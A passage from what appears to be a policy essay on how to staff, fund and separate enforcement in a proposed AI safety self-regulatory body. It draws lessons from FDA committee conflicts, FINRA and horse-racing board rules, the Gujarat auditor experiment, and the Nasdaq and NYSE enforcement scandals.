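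The FDA recused committee members in only 1 percent of attendances in those years, although 28 percent involved a disclosed conflict. The agency automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company, but it could let members with smaller stakes take part. Stricter rules can deprive a committee of expertise it needs. When one committee met to consider whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar harmed the heart, it had no cardiologist, partly because its only one had a conflict. Lurie and colleagues reply that seven of the 16 committees kept their conflict rates at or below 20 percent, so an agency can find experts with few ties if it tries. That may be harder in frontier AI, where developers employ many of the specialists.

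### Disclosure without anything else

In January 2002, the FDA began asking committee members to disclose the type and value of their financial interests before meetings on specific products. Compliance with the guidance was 94 percent or more, but the share of members with conflicts, the number of recusals and the number of restrictions on taking part barely changed.

The guidance didn't require members to name the competitor with which they had a tie, and the share who did so fell from 54 percent to 1 percent. Lurie and colleagues did not test whether disclosure changed anybody's vote, so it may still have done some good in meetings. David Rothman, a professor of social medicine at Columbia, argued in the same issue of the Milbank Quarterly as Pham-Kanter's study that doctors would probably behave differently when people were watching.

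Committee members can also have ties to industry through organizations they are active in, rather than through personal payments. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) examined 234 voting meetings of FDA committees from 2013 to 2022. At 38 percent of them, at least one patient or consumer representative, whose role is to speak for the public, was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11 percent, the group had money from the company whose drug was under review.

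The representatives often didn't mention these ties at the meeting. The FDA's disclosure form covers such relationships in a section called "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2 percent of the form and doesn't require a list. The agency can authorize a member to take part despite an apparent lack of impartiality. It did so at 27 percent of meetings but has never published these waivers.

Kanter and Mankowitz measured how common the ties were, not whether they changed votes. Their numbers are probably too low, since they could count only the donors that groups made public. Similar ties could arise in any AI body that reserves seats for civil society, because a candidate with no contract or shares may lead a group that depends on a developer's donations. Disclosure rules for these seats would have to cover the organization's donors as well as the member's own income.

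Public comment has a similar weakness. PharmaVoice reported on an analysis of 1,481 testimonies at FDA committee meetings over nine years, in which 43 percent of speakers disclosed a conflict. The FDA encourages disclosure but doesn't require it. According to HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval*, 82 percent of all speakers supported approval, and those who disclosed a conflict were 11 percent more likely to support it than those who didn't. Almost all patients with experience of a drug supported it, so much of the imbalance comes from who chooses to speak.

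### Writing standards

A safety board would spend much of its time writing rules, and two studies of standard-setters deal with that work. In *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, Allen and Ramanna (2012) examined whether the careers and politics of Financial Accounting Standards Board members and SEC commissioners predicted the kinds of rules they would propose. Board members who had worked in financial services were more likely to propose standards that made accounts more "relevant", meaning more useful for investors' decisions, and less "reliable", meaning harder to verify.

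Members of this board give up their outside jobs when they join, so all of them would count as independent under the usual definition. Even so, differences in their earlier careers were associated with differences in the rules. Reasonable accountants disagree about how much reliability to give up for relevance, so neither kind of rule is simply the industry's choice. The study therefore shows a difference in outlook but doesn't prove capture. For an AI board, it suggests that a former developer employee with no remaining shares could still see a trade-off between speed and caution the way the company did, and that a former safety campaigner could still see it the way the campaign did.

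In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) measured delays in standard setting at the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose volunteer committees write many of the internet's technical standards. Between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became commercial, a growing share of participants came from private companies. Simcoe called this share the "suit-to-beard ratio".

Some delay is useful because engineers may be improving the design. To separate this from delay caused by bargaining, Simcoe compared standards with a second type of document the committees publish. These documents go through the same publication process but describe an idea without endorsing it, so nobody wins or loses when one appears. If company participation slowed the standards but not the other documents, the likely cause was a fight over whose technology would win.

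In the 2010 draft of Simcoe's article, each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time needed for a standard. Participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies roughly eight more months for a typical standard. The effect was larger where the technology was changing faster. Proposals from academics and nonprofits took three to six months longer than others, which Simcoe attributed to these groups being less able or willing to make concessions.

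This study has the strongest design among the studies of rules because it has a control group inside the same committees. But it measures how many people from companies take part, not how many seats they hold. It also concerns a body that works by consensus, where anyone with a serious objection can slow a decision, whereas a board that decides by majority vote could outvote them. The participants disagreed about whose technology would become the standard, but AI developers who all gain from a late rule could delay it without disagreeing. Simcoe's last finding also complicates the case for more independent drafters, since outsiders with firm views might take longer to reach agreement.

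### Why the numbers can't separate seats from the states that create them

Legislatures usually add public members to a board for a reason, and that reason may itself affect the board's decisions. Suppose a newspaper reveals that a state's medical board ignored complaints about a dangerous surgeon, and the legislature responds by adding three public members, doubling the budget and replacing the director. If penalties rise the following year, a researcher who knows only about the new seats will attribute the increase to them.

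The bias can also run the other way. States with the worst-run boards may be the first to add public members, which would make public members look useless even if they help. Statistical controls for income, population and party can reduce these errors, but they require recorded data, and the strength of a profession's lobby is hard to measure.

Following the same boards over time would control for fixed differences between states, but it would require boards whose membership changed, preferably while little else did. The Supreme Court's 2015 ruling against North Carolina's dental board seemed likely to prompt such changes, because it put other practitioner-run boards at risk of antitrust suits. But Cato found that no state has since reduced the industry's control over its dental board. Georgia, Michigan and North Dakota added seats for people with a conflict of interest.

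The drug committees avoid the problem of comparing states, but a similar problem arises when comparing their members. Companies choose their consultants, and they may choose experts who already think well of the product. The data can show that members with ties vote differently, but not how the same members would have voted without the money.

### What would settle it

Choosing experts at random would show whether ties to companies affect votes on drug committees. The FDA added at least one temporary voting expert in 86 percent of the meetings that Lurie and colleagues studied, and usually added about four. It could draw these experts by lot from a list of qualified people, some with ties and some without. If the two groups had similar expertise and those with ties still voted for sponsors' drugs more often, selection by the companies could not explain the difference within that list. The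 experiment would require the FDA to seat people with known conflicts, which it has done for years through waivers.

The best available design would use states whose boards move from a practitioner majority to a public majority in different years, while keeping the same staff, budget and method of appointment. Boards that had not yet changed would serve as the comparison. Researchers would need the record of each vote as well as the final rules. If the boards that changed then passed a series of rules over the practitioners' objections, and the others showed no similar shift, that would be clear evidence that independent seats affect decisions. If rules and penalties stayed the same after several such changes, the case for adding independent seats would be weak, and reformers would do better to focus on staff.

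An AI body could begin collecting this evidence at its first meeting by publishing how each type of member voted. Votes alone would be hard to interpret, because industry members who expect to lose may compromise beforehand, and the vote would then be unanimous even though the independents had changed the outcome. The body would also need to publish the standard its staff first proposed, so that outsiders could see whether the board made it stricter or weaker before the vote.

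## Who chooses and pays the people who are meant to be independent

Votes on new drugs suggest that a close tie to one company can sway how a person votes. A seat reserved for an independent member therefore protects the public only if that member has no such tie and doesn't owe the appointment to the industry. This is hard to arrange in AI because many experts have ties to a developer.

### Three written tests

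FINRA's by-laws define an industry governor as someone who has run, worked for or controlled a brokerage firm, or worked or consulted for an SRO, in the past year. A public governor must fall outside that group and have no "material business relationship" with a brokerage firm or an SRO. The by-laws don't define that phrase, so a retired broker who still owns shares in a firm could qualify after a year unless someone decided that the shares were material. Governors must report any change in their status at once, and the rest of the board can end the term of a governor who no longer qualifies for the seat.

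Congress wrote a stricter test for horse racing. The U.S. Code's *Recognition of the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority* gives the Authority five independent directors, one of whom must be the chair, and four from the industry. The law bars anyone who has a financial interest in the horses it covers or supplies them with goods or services. It also bars officers of industry groups, and the employees, business partners and immediate families of all these people. Read literally, these bars apply to the industry directors too, so a trainers' seat would go to someone who knows training but no longer earns money from racehorses. An AI body could copy this by giving its industry seats to engineers who have left AI developers and sold their shares, which would keep their expertise on the board and remove most of the financial conflict.

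Futures exchanges, which police their own members under the oversight of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), have fewer outsiders on their boards but reserve one area for them. The CFTC first proposed that public directors make up at least half of each board, but later set the standard at 35 percent or more (CFTC, 2007). This standard is part of a "safe harbor", so an exchange that adopts the whole package satisfies its duty to minimize conflicts of interest.

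Public directors must have no relationship with the exchange that could reasonably affect their judgment, and each exchange's board decides whether its own public directors qualify. The current rules, reproduced on CustomsMobile, automatically exclude the exchange's staff, its members, and the officers and directors of member firms. They also exclude anyone who receives, personally or through a firm, more than $100,000 a year from the exchange for legal, accounting or consulting work. The exclusions apply to close family too, and to any such ties within the past year.

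If public directors hold 35 percent of a 20-seat board, the other 13 directors can outvote the seven of them. The protection comes instead from a Regulatory Oversight Committee made up only of public directors. It reviews the budget, hiring, firing and pay of the exchange's regulatory staff, and the chief regulatory officer reports to it. It can only advise the board on new rules.

| | FINRA | Horseracing Authority | Futures exchanges |
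|---|---|---|---|
| Independent seats | 11 of 22 | 5 of 9 | At least 35 percent |
| Past ties that disqualify | Within one year | Current ties only | Within one year |
| Family ties | Not in the definition | Disqualify | Disqualify |
| Who judges independence | FINRA's corporate secretary certifies it | Nominating committee proposes candidates | The exchange's own board |
| Chair | Currently an industry governor | Must be independent | Not specified |

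### FINRA's public governors and their critics

In 2017, PIABA complained about FINRA's loose definition of a public governor. It found that many public governors had joined the board after long careers on Wall Street, while investor advocates seldom got a seat. Its main example was William Heyman, FINRA's chairman and a public governor, who was also chief investment officer of the insurer Travelers. He had joined the board of FINRA's predecessor as an industry governor. The predecessor reclassified him as "non-industry" in 2005 and as "public" in 2006, though he had worked for Travelers throughout.

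Heyman also sat on the board of Bank Leumi USA, which owned a FINRA member firm, and his wife was a director of another company with FINRA members among its subsidiaries. PIABA added that he had served for about 14 years, although the by-laws limit directors to two consecutive three-year terms. That limit applies to terms after a transition period that ended in 2010, which may explain some of the difference. The case shows that a body that classifies its own directors can turn an industry member into a public one even if the member's job stays the same, though it doesn't show how Heyman voted.

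FINRA spokeswoman Michelle Ong replied in Financial Advisor's *PIABA Says Finra Governors Too Close to Member Firms* that every governor, whatever their classification, "is responsible for serving in an unbiased and objective manner", and that FINRA had asked for public comment on its transparency that year. But if this duty were enough, FINRA would not need separate public seats. PIABA's members have their own interest, since they represent investors in disputes with brokers.

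The board has changed since then, but its public governors still come largely from finance and its regulators. FINRA listed 11 of them in August 2026. Two held senior posts at Piper Sandler and Morgan Stanley, two ran the SEC division that oversees trading, and one chaired Ontario's securities regulator. The general counsel of the Texas teachers' pension fund comes closest to representing ordinary investors. Former regulators know the business but haven't profited from it in the same way, so counting them as finance people would overstate the problem.

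The SEC has done little to check such ties. A 2012 report by the Government Accountability Office, which PIABA cites, found that the SEC had periodically confirmed that FINRA's board had the required mix of seats but had not examined conflicts of interest or recusals. The SEC is stricter with its own staff, who may not work for or sit on the board of a company it regulates. If the supervisor of an AI self-regulatory body only counted seats, it would miss a reclassification like Heyman's, because the totals would still be correct.

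### How many votes the industry needs

If a board's industry members vote together and everyone is present, the number of independent votes they need to pass a motion is the smallest majority of the board minus the number of industry members. On a board with 12 independents and 10 industry members, a majority is 12, so they need two independents. On a board with eight independents and five industry members, a majority is seven, so they again need two.

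The number of independents' votes that industry members need for a majority depends only on the size of the independents' lead, whatever the size of the board. If the lead is d seats, they need half of d, rounded down, plus one. They therefore need two votes to overcome the lead of two or three seats that Thomas recommends, and three to overcome a lead of four or five.

Because a tie defeats a motion, industry members can need fewer independent votes to block one than to pass one. To block a motion they need half of d, rounded up, which is one independent if the lead is two and two if it is three. A lead of three therefore makes a strict rule harder to block than a lead of two does, though it makes a weak rule no harder to pass. Thomas leaves the choice between two and three open, and an AI body should choose three.

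| Independent and industry seats | Independents needed to pass a motion | Independents needed to block one | Independent absences that let industry pass a motion alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 (horse racing) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 and 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 and 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 and 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The industry is more likely to win over two independent members on a large board than on a small one. Suppose each independent has a one-in-ten chance of siding with the industry on a given vote, and they decide separately. The chance that at least two do so is about 19 percent with eight independents and about 34 percent with 12. A fixed lead of independents over industry members therefore gives less protection as the board grows. A fixed ratio, such as two independents for each industry member, would hold up better.

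The chief executive's vote can further reduce the public governors' lead on FINRA's board. In 2017 the board had 13 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive. If the chief executive sided with the industry governors, they needed two public governors to pass a motion. With 11 public governors, they need one. The by-laws let the board set the exact number of public governors. FINRA still counted 12 public seats in an announcement early in 2026, and its April election notice put the board at 22 to 25 members, which allows 11 to 14 public seats (FINRA, 2026). A statute for an AI body should fix the ratio of public to industry seats, because otherwise the board could shrink the independent members' lead by having fewer public seats.

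Absences can also undo the public governors' lead. If three public governors are absent, the industry governors outnumber the remaining public governors and the chief executive 10 to 9. FINRA's quorum is a majority of the board, including at least half of the public governors, so a meeting would be valid with six public governors, all 10 industry governors and the chief executive. The industry governors could then win a vote 10 to 7. Governors may join by phone, which makes absences rarer, but they may not vote by proxy, so an absent governor's vote is lost.

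The horse-racing statute tries to guard against this by requiring the presence of "a majority of independent members" for board approvals. The four industry members could still outvote the independents if the phrase means that only three of the five independents must attend, but not if it means that independents must be a majority of everyone present. An AI statute could avoid the ambiguity by requiring that any decision to weaken or delay a standard also win a majority of the independents, counted separately. FINRA has used separate counts for a narrower purpose. For three years after its founding in 2007, only the group from the same predecessor body could vote to remove certain governors.

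It also matters who chairs the board. Scott Curtis, the chief operating officer of the brokerage company Raymond James Financial, has chaired FINRA's board since February 2025, and FINRA reported in July 2026 that the board had re-elected him. The chair and the chief executive can each put items on the agenda, so the chair alone can't keep a subject off it, but the by-laws' rules on meetings don't let an ordinary public governor add items. In horse racing, Congress avoided this issue by reserving the chair for an independent member.

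### Which AI experts would qualify

It could be easy to find two votes if the definition of independence allowed people with a financial stake. If AI developers are substituted for brokers, horse owners or exchange members, the three written tests produce different results on whether the kinds of people an AI board would want count as independent.

| Candidate | FINRA's test | Horse-racing test | Futures test |
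|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who left a developer 18 months ago and kept shares | Depends on whether the shares are "material" | Barred | Left to the board's judgment |
| Professor who earns $80,000 a year consulting for a developer | Probably barred | Barred | Left to the board's judgment |
| Researcher paid by a grant from a developer's foundation | Unclear, since a grant may not be a "business" tie | Unclear, for the same reason | Left to the board's judgment |

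The futures test handles the professor's case worst because its $100,000 limit counts payments from the exchange but not from the exchange's members. If an AI body copied the test unchanged, the limit would apply to consulting for the body itself but not to consulting for Google. The horse-racing test is the best starting point because it covers financial interests of any size, including those of relatives.

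None of the three was written with research grants in mind, and grants are common in AI safety. A researcher who depends on money from the OpenAI Foundation, for instance, has a reason to avoid a quarrel with OpenAI, even though the foundation is a nonprofit. An AI rule would have to cover grants, donated computing time and stock options, as well as donors to a candidate's employer.

One year is also a short look-back period, because a person who spent a decade at a developer may still have friends there and may hope to return. The three definitions cover past and present ties but not future jobs, although the prospect of a well-paid post can influence a director as much as a past job. Barring directors from working for a developer for two years after they leave the board would reduce that influence.

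Stricter tests of independence leave fewer people eligible. An expert might give up a large income to serve, judging by Thomas's figure of roughly $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. A body could let a candidate place shares in a trust that must sell them by a set date, and bar the candidate from voting until then. It could also apply the strictest test only to directors, who vote, and let people with disclosed ties advise them. These measures would be safer than a loose definition of independence, which would leave outsiders unable to tell which independent directors had a financial stake.

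### Who picks the first board

A good definition of independence limits who may serve, but someone still has to choose among the eligible candidates. When FINRA began in 2007, its founders chose the public governors. The parent company of the New York Stock Exchange appointed five, the board of the old dealers' association appointed five more, and the two boards jointly chose another. Since then, the governors have filled the public seats themselves from a list that their nominating committee draws up.

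The Massachusetts Securities Division objected at the time that the body would be "fundamentally flawed" if the industry chose the investors' representatives, even indirectly. It wanted groups such as the Consumer Federation of America and the association of state securities regulators to help choose them. The complaints about Heyman ten years later fit that prediction but don't prove it, because a board that wanted financial expertise might have picked similar people without trying to please the industry.

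Horse racing put a nominating committee between the industry and the board. The committee, made up of seven independent people from business, sports and academia, selected the first directors of the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority and now recommends candidates for vacancies. The Authority's founding documents named the seven, so whoever wrote those documents had a large say in the selection. According to American Farriers Journal's *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority Appoints Board, Committee Members*, the committee considered more than 160 nominations. One of its two leaders, Leonard Coleman, was a former director of the racetrack company Churchill Downs, which the statute allowed because its bars apply only to current ties.

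SAFA looks closer to FINRA's beginning, because its founders have been drawing up the list of possible leaders. If they chose all eight independent members of a 13-seat board, they could pick honest people who agreed that current models were safe enough. No test of financial ties would detect that, and the board would rarely need an industry vote to reach the result the founders wanted.

Thomas's alternative is dual approval, in which both the industry governors and the sitting independents must approve each candidate. This has an advantage over a board chosen by the founders. If developers like one candidate because they expect leniency, safety campaigners like another because they expect severity, and both sides respect a third, the founders would choose the first. Under dual approval, the independents could reject the first and the industry governors could reject the second, which leaves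 the third.

Dual approval works only if the independent members who vote on appointments are actually independent. If the founders had picked the first eight, those eight would judge every successor, and the rule would preserve the founders' preferences for years. Dual approval can therefore maintain a balanced board but not create one. Thomas would settle the first appointments through the statute, but SAFA has no statute. Its founders could get part of the same benefit by asking outsiders, such as universities, insurers and the state attorneys general, to fill the independent seats from a published list of candidates.

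Dual approval also gives the industry governors a reason to stall, because each empty independent seat reduces the independents' majority. With four industry governors, a candidate needs three of their votes, so two companies can block anyone. On a board of 12 independents and 10 industry governors, three independent vacancies would give the industry a majority. FINRA's by-laws reduce this problem by letting a governor stay until a successor takes over, though this doesn't help after a resignation. An AI body could go further and suspend one industry vote for each independent seat that stayed empty beyond, say, 90 days, which would cancel the advantage gained by stalling.

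Reappointment creates a less obvious form of dependence. A FINRA public governor who wants a second three-year term needs the support of a board on which the industry holds nearly half the votes. A single, longer term would remove that need. Thomas's terms of more than four years would help only if they could not be renewed.

### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients

The strongest evidence on who should choose and pay an independent person comes from factory audits, not boards. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire a private auditor, who measured their air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator.

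The system already had safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, the regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, and no audit firm could check the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

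The researchers took all 473 factories subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to a new system. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
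- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked factories that had stayed under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7 percent of these factories as over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 percent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with about a fifth of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as legal.

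Under the new system, false reports of this kind fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the factories the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come from more honest firms joining the new system. Some false reporting continued, with more readings just under the limit than the colleges' checks could explain.

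About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system, mostly because of less water pollution. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues defend the larger figure because those factories had a record of violations.

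The share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly, because the worst polluters made nearly all the cuts. The regulator seldom imposed its harshest penalties on factories slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit. Honest reports changed a factory's behavior when it had reason to fear the consequences. Independent testers for an AI body would likewise achieve little if nobody acted on a failed test.

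The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, since every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depends on the others. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take the higher pay without reporting accurately. With checks alone, an auditor who needed to be hired again would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. The pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. This is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, but something else could have changed at the same time.

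The new system cost about $1,300 per factory and may have brought benefits of about $7,300, a tentative estimate that depends on how much harm the pollution would have done. The regulator began changing its rules in response to the results, according to a summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues. They also warn that the gains might shrink over time if the people doing the checks began colluding with the auditors.

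The audits in the White House accord resemble Gujarat's old system, because each AI company will choose and pay its own auditor. Google's proposed FARO would have the same flaw. An AI body could instead assign evaluators at random, pay them from a common fund and have a second team rerun one test in five. Random assignment would be weaker in AI, though. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, so an evaluator could expect to meet the same developer again. Evaluators would also need time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this takes a long time.

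The study didn't test directors, but a public governor hoping for reappointment is in much the same position as an auditor hoping to be rehired. That similarity supports long single terms and appointment by outsiders.

### Fees or a levy

The body as a whole can depend on its members' fees, as an auditor depends on a client's. If five developers split a $200 million budget equally, the body would lose $40 million when one left. Compulsory membership limits this threat because a brokerage firm that doesn't pay FINRA can lose its membership. SAFA would lack that power, and a founder that disliked a ruling could leave and stop paying. Refusing to pay can work even in an established system, as when American accountants cut off funding for their oversight board's reviews of auditor independence.

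In horse racing, the Authority divides its budget among the states according to the number of times horses start in races, and the states or the Authority collect the money from people in the sport. No single stable can pay enough to gain influence over the Authority. The budget vote is the weak point, because any increase of more than 5 percent needs two-thirds of the board, or six of nine directors, and the five independents can't approve one without an industry director's vote. Under the U.S. Code, the Authority's fines also go into its own budget, which gives it a small incentive to fine more. An AI body's costs would probably grow quickly with the number and complexity of models, so a minority able to block large budget increases could weaken enforcement without voting against a rule.

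Thomas's levy on companies that sell computing power would spread the cost much more widely, even to people who run foreign or open-source models on American servers. If taxed spending were $200 billion a year, a 0.1 percent levy would raise the same $200 million. The statutory minimum rate would matter most, because a company has little leverage over a payment it can't legally reduce.

Developers would still have some influence under the levy. Google builds frontier models and sells computing power, and the other large cloud companies, Amazon and Microsoft, have invested in Anthropic and OpenAI. These companies would be among the largest payers. A fixed rate would stop them from bargaining over how much they pay, but they could still lobby Congress to lower the rate and publicly present the levy as a tax on every business that uses AI.

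If the levy covered only sales of computing power, a developer that trains models in its own data centers could contribute almost nothing while a smaller rival that rented its servers paid in full. To prevent this, the statute would have to tax a company's own use at a comparable rate, which would require estimating what that computing power would have cost on the market. Member fees avoid this problem and could make up the shortfall if the law fixed the formula and gave the board no power to waive it.

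## Can enforcement be kept apart from members' business? The securities record

A self-regulatory body with a well-chosen board and secure funding can still go easy on its members if the people who decide which cases to pursue depend on those members in some other way. The usual remedy is functional separation, which keeps enforcement staff apart from the staff who serve members.

Two large American self-regulators adopted this remedy after scandals. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which owned the Nasdaq stock market, did so in 1996, and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) followed in 2003. FINRA inherited both reforms when the two regulators merged in 2007.

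### Missing prices on Nasdaq

The NASD began in 1939 as the self-regulator for dealers who traded shares outside the stock exchanges. In 1971 it opened Nasdaq, an electronic market for those shares, and from then on it both owned the market and policed the firms that traded there. By the mid-1990s Nasdaq was the second-largest stock market in the United States.

Dealers known as market makers each displayed a price at which they would buy a share (the bid) and a higher price at which they would sell one (the ask). Investors sold at the highest bid and bought at the lowest ask, and the gap between those two prices, called the spread, was part of the dealers' pay. The average stock had 11 market makers, so competition should have kept the spread narrow.

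Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that dealers almost never used the odd eighths, such as $20 1/8 or $20 3/8, for 70 of 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks, including Apple. If every dealer quotes only quarters, the spread can't fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares at $20.25 and immediately sold them at $20 would lose $250. If one dealer had offered to sell at $20 1/8, the loss would have been $125.

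A dealer had little to gain from making that offer. Brokerage firms usually filled their own customers' orders at the best price any dealer displayed. A dealer who narrowed the spread therefore won few of the other dealers' customers but cut those dealers' profit on each trade, which gave them a strong reason to stop it.

According to the SEC, traders who quoted odd eighths in the wrong stocks received angry phone calls, and some dealers refused to trade with them. One trader said the calls had worked on him when he was young because he "wanted to be accepted". The Justice Department found no evidence that all the dealers had ever expressly agreed to avoid odd eighths in those stocks, so this was a custom they enforced on one another.

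Some economists thought the pattern had an innocent cause. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* attributes it to sending orders to a preferred dealer, which weakens the incentive to quote a better price. That may explain the wide spreads, but not the phone calls. It also fits poorly with the dealers' behavior on Instinet, a private trading system where quotes were anonymous and didn't affect the prices the public paid. There they used odd and even eighths about equally for the same stocks, and about 85 percent of their quotes were better than the best price on Nasdaq.

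Newspapers reported the study on May 26 and 27, 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994) that on May 27 dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and that average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Publicity may not have been the only cause, because a senior NASD official had told dealers at a May 24 meeting that they should narrow their spreads.

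### What the NASD knew and what it did

The NASD had heard about the custom years earlier. In June 1990 its Trading Committee, made up largely of market makers, discussed the "ethic" against narrowing spreads and the phone calls that followed when someone broke it. The committee decided to leave the matter to a traders' trade association. In 1992 a senior official described the peer pressure in a memo to the NASD's top managers and recommended protecting dealers who competed on price, but the NASD still did not investigate. After the 1994 study appeared, it publicly denied the problem and paid for research to discredit the findings.

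Member firms had a majority on the NASD's board, but the dealers' power came mostly from the committees of members that ran much of the organization from day to day. District committees decided whether staff could bring a disciplinary case, judged the case, and approved or rejected new members. An investigator who suspected a large dealer therefore needed permission from that dealer's colleagues and competitors to bring a case.

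The SEC's comparison of how the NASD enforced different rules is the best evidence of what this arrangement did. Small investors could use an automatic system that filled their orders at the displayed price. Some firms specialized in using it to trade with dealers whose prices were out of date, and dealers hated these firms. The NASD set up a phone line for reporting violations of that system's rules, sent examiners to inspect the firms, and delayed membership applications from people likely to use the system heavily.

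Dealers who broke rules got gentler treatment. The law required dealers to honor the prices they displayed, but the NASD enforced this only if the injured party complained in writing. In 1994 the firms that used the automatic system filed several thousand such complaints, and a committee threw out most of them, using criteria that conflicted with the SEC's rule. The NASD brought few formal cases of this kind against firms that also belonged to the NYSE, a group that included the largest in the industry. It brought two in 1991, two in 1992, none in 1993 and two in 1994, then 13 in 1995, when it knew that the SEC was concerned.

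The NASD made things worse by treating member firms as customers and asking them to rate individual examiners, which gave examiners a reason to play down any problems they found. When staff brought a disciplinary case in 1992, a senior official congratulated them on the quality of service they had given "our market maker customers".

Commercial rivalry also influenced the NASD. It saw wide spreads mainly as a threat to Nasdaq's ability to compete with the NYSE for company listings, so it looked for ways to make Nasdaq more attractive and did not ask whether dealers were breaking the law. One remedy was a rule that tied each dealer's permitted spread to the narrowest spreads in the same stock. The SEC thought the rule might have backfired by giving dealers another reason to discourage others from narrowing their spreads.

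None of these practices was entirely new. An SEC study in 1963 had described dealers who failed to honor their prices, shared customers' information and let committees set wide spreads. The SEC admitted in 1996 that it shared responsibility for preventing such conduct.

### The 1996 reforms

The SEC opened its formal inquiry in the fall of 1994. In November the NASD's board appointed a committee under Warren Rudman, a former US senator, to review how the organization governed itself, but the committee's instructions excluded the matters the SEC was investigating. Its report, issued in September 1995, was still severe. It described the Trading Committee as "a dealers' committee" that had filled a gap left by a weak board. It recommended putting regulation and the Nasdaq market into separate subsidiaries, with public members holding at least half the seats on the boards of the parent and both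 subsidiaries.

The NASD carried out most of this in early 1996. People from outside the industry gained a majority on its main board and half the seats on the boards of the new subsidiaries, NASD Regulation and the Nasdaq Stock Market. In August the SEC published its findings, censured the NASD and settled the case without requiring the NASD to admit the findings.

The settlement was much more detailed than the board reform. District committees lost the power to block charges, and professional hearing officers took over running disciplinary hearings, although industry people kept a majority on each panel. The NASD promised to protect its staff from members' commercial pressure, create an internal audit team that reported to the board, and record every order from receipt to completion. It also committed $100 million over about five years to surveillance and enforcement.

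It is hard to credit the new board with the first improvements, because dealers began using more odd eighths in 1994 and the NASD brought more cases in 1995, before the board changed in 1996. Outside pressure produced those early changes. The SEC's main remedy for the spreads was a set of market rules, which it phased in from January 1997. According to Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003), the most significant rule added the prices dealers posted on systems such as Instinet to Nasdaq's public display. This made it harder for dealers to offer better prices to each other than to the public, regardless of who sat on the NASD's board.

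Removing the district committees' veto is a better test of separation because it changed who could stop a case. Adding a few more public seats to the main board would not have done that by itself. An AI body that gave a committee of developers' engineers the final say on charges would recreate the NASD's problem, even if independent members controlled its board.

### Specialists on the New York Stock Exchange

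On the NYSE's trading floor, by contrast, a trader called a specialist matched customers' orders for each stock. If one customer wanted to buy and another wanted to sell, the specialist had to pair them and stay out of the trade. Specialists could trade for their own firms only when needed, for example when a seller had no buyer.

From 1999 to 2003 many specialists broke this rule. Suppose a buyer and a seller could have traded 1,000 shares with each other at $30. The specialist instead bought the seller's shares for the firm at $29.98, sold them to the buyer at $30.03 and kept the $50 difference. The NYSE called this "interpositioning". In "trading ahead", a similar practice, the specialist traded with one customer for the firm's own account and left the other with a worse price. All seven specialist firms that traded shares took part, and customers lost more than $158 million, according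 to the SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2005).

The exchange's computer system for catching specialists who traded ahead missed most of them because of its settings. It ignored any order that had been visible for less than 90 seconds, later 60. Until June 2002 it also ignored trades when the gap between the specialist's buying and selling prices was below 6.25 cents, although share prices had moved in single cents for nearly a year and a half. It would not have flagged the specialist in the example, whose prices were five cents apart.

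Few alerts led to any penalty. Between 1999 and 2002:

- The system produced almost 4,000 alerts.
- Analysts generally checked one randomly chosen day a month for each firm, and usually no more than three alerts from that day. They judged about three-quarters of the alerts they checked to be likely violations.
- They referred about 200 alerts for further investigation.
- The exchange issued six warning letters and 24 fines, which came to about $17,500 in all.
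- Investigators sent no case of this kind to the exchange's enforcement division.

The fines came to about one nine-thousandth of what customers lost over the whole period. In 2001 a firm said that most of 28 violations were "inadvertent clerical error", and investigators accepted this without interviewing the specialist, even though pairing two customers took two keystrokes and trading ahead of one took several more. In another case investigators dropped a possible violation because the customer had lost only $37, although many such small violations added up to tens of millions of dollars.

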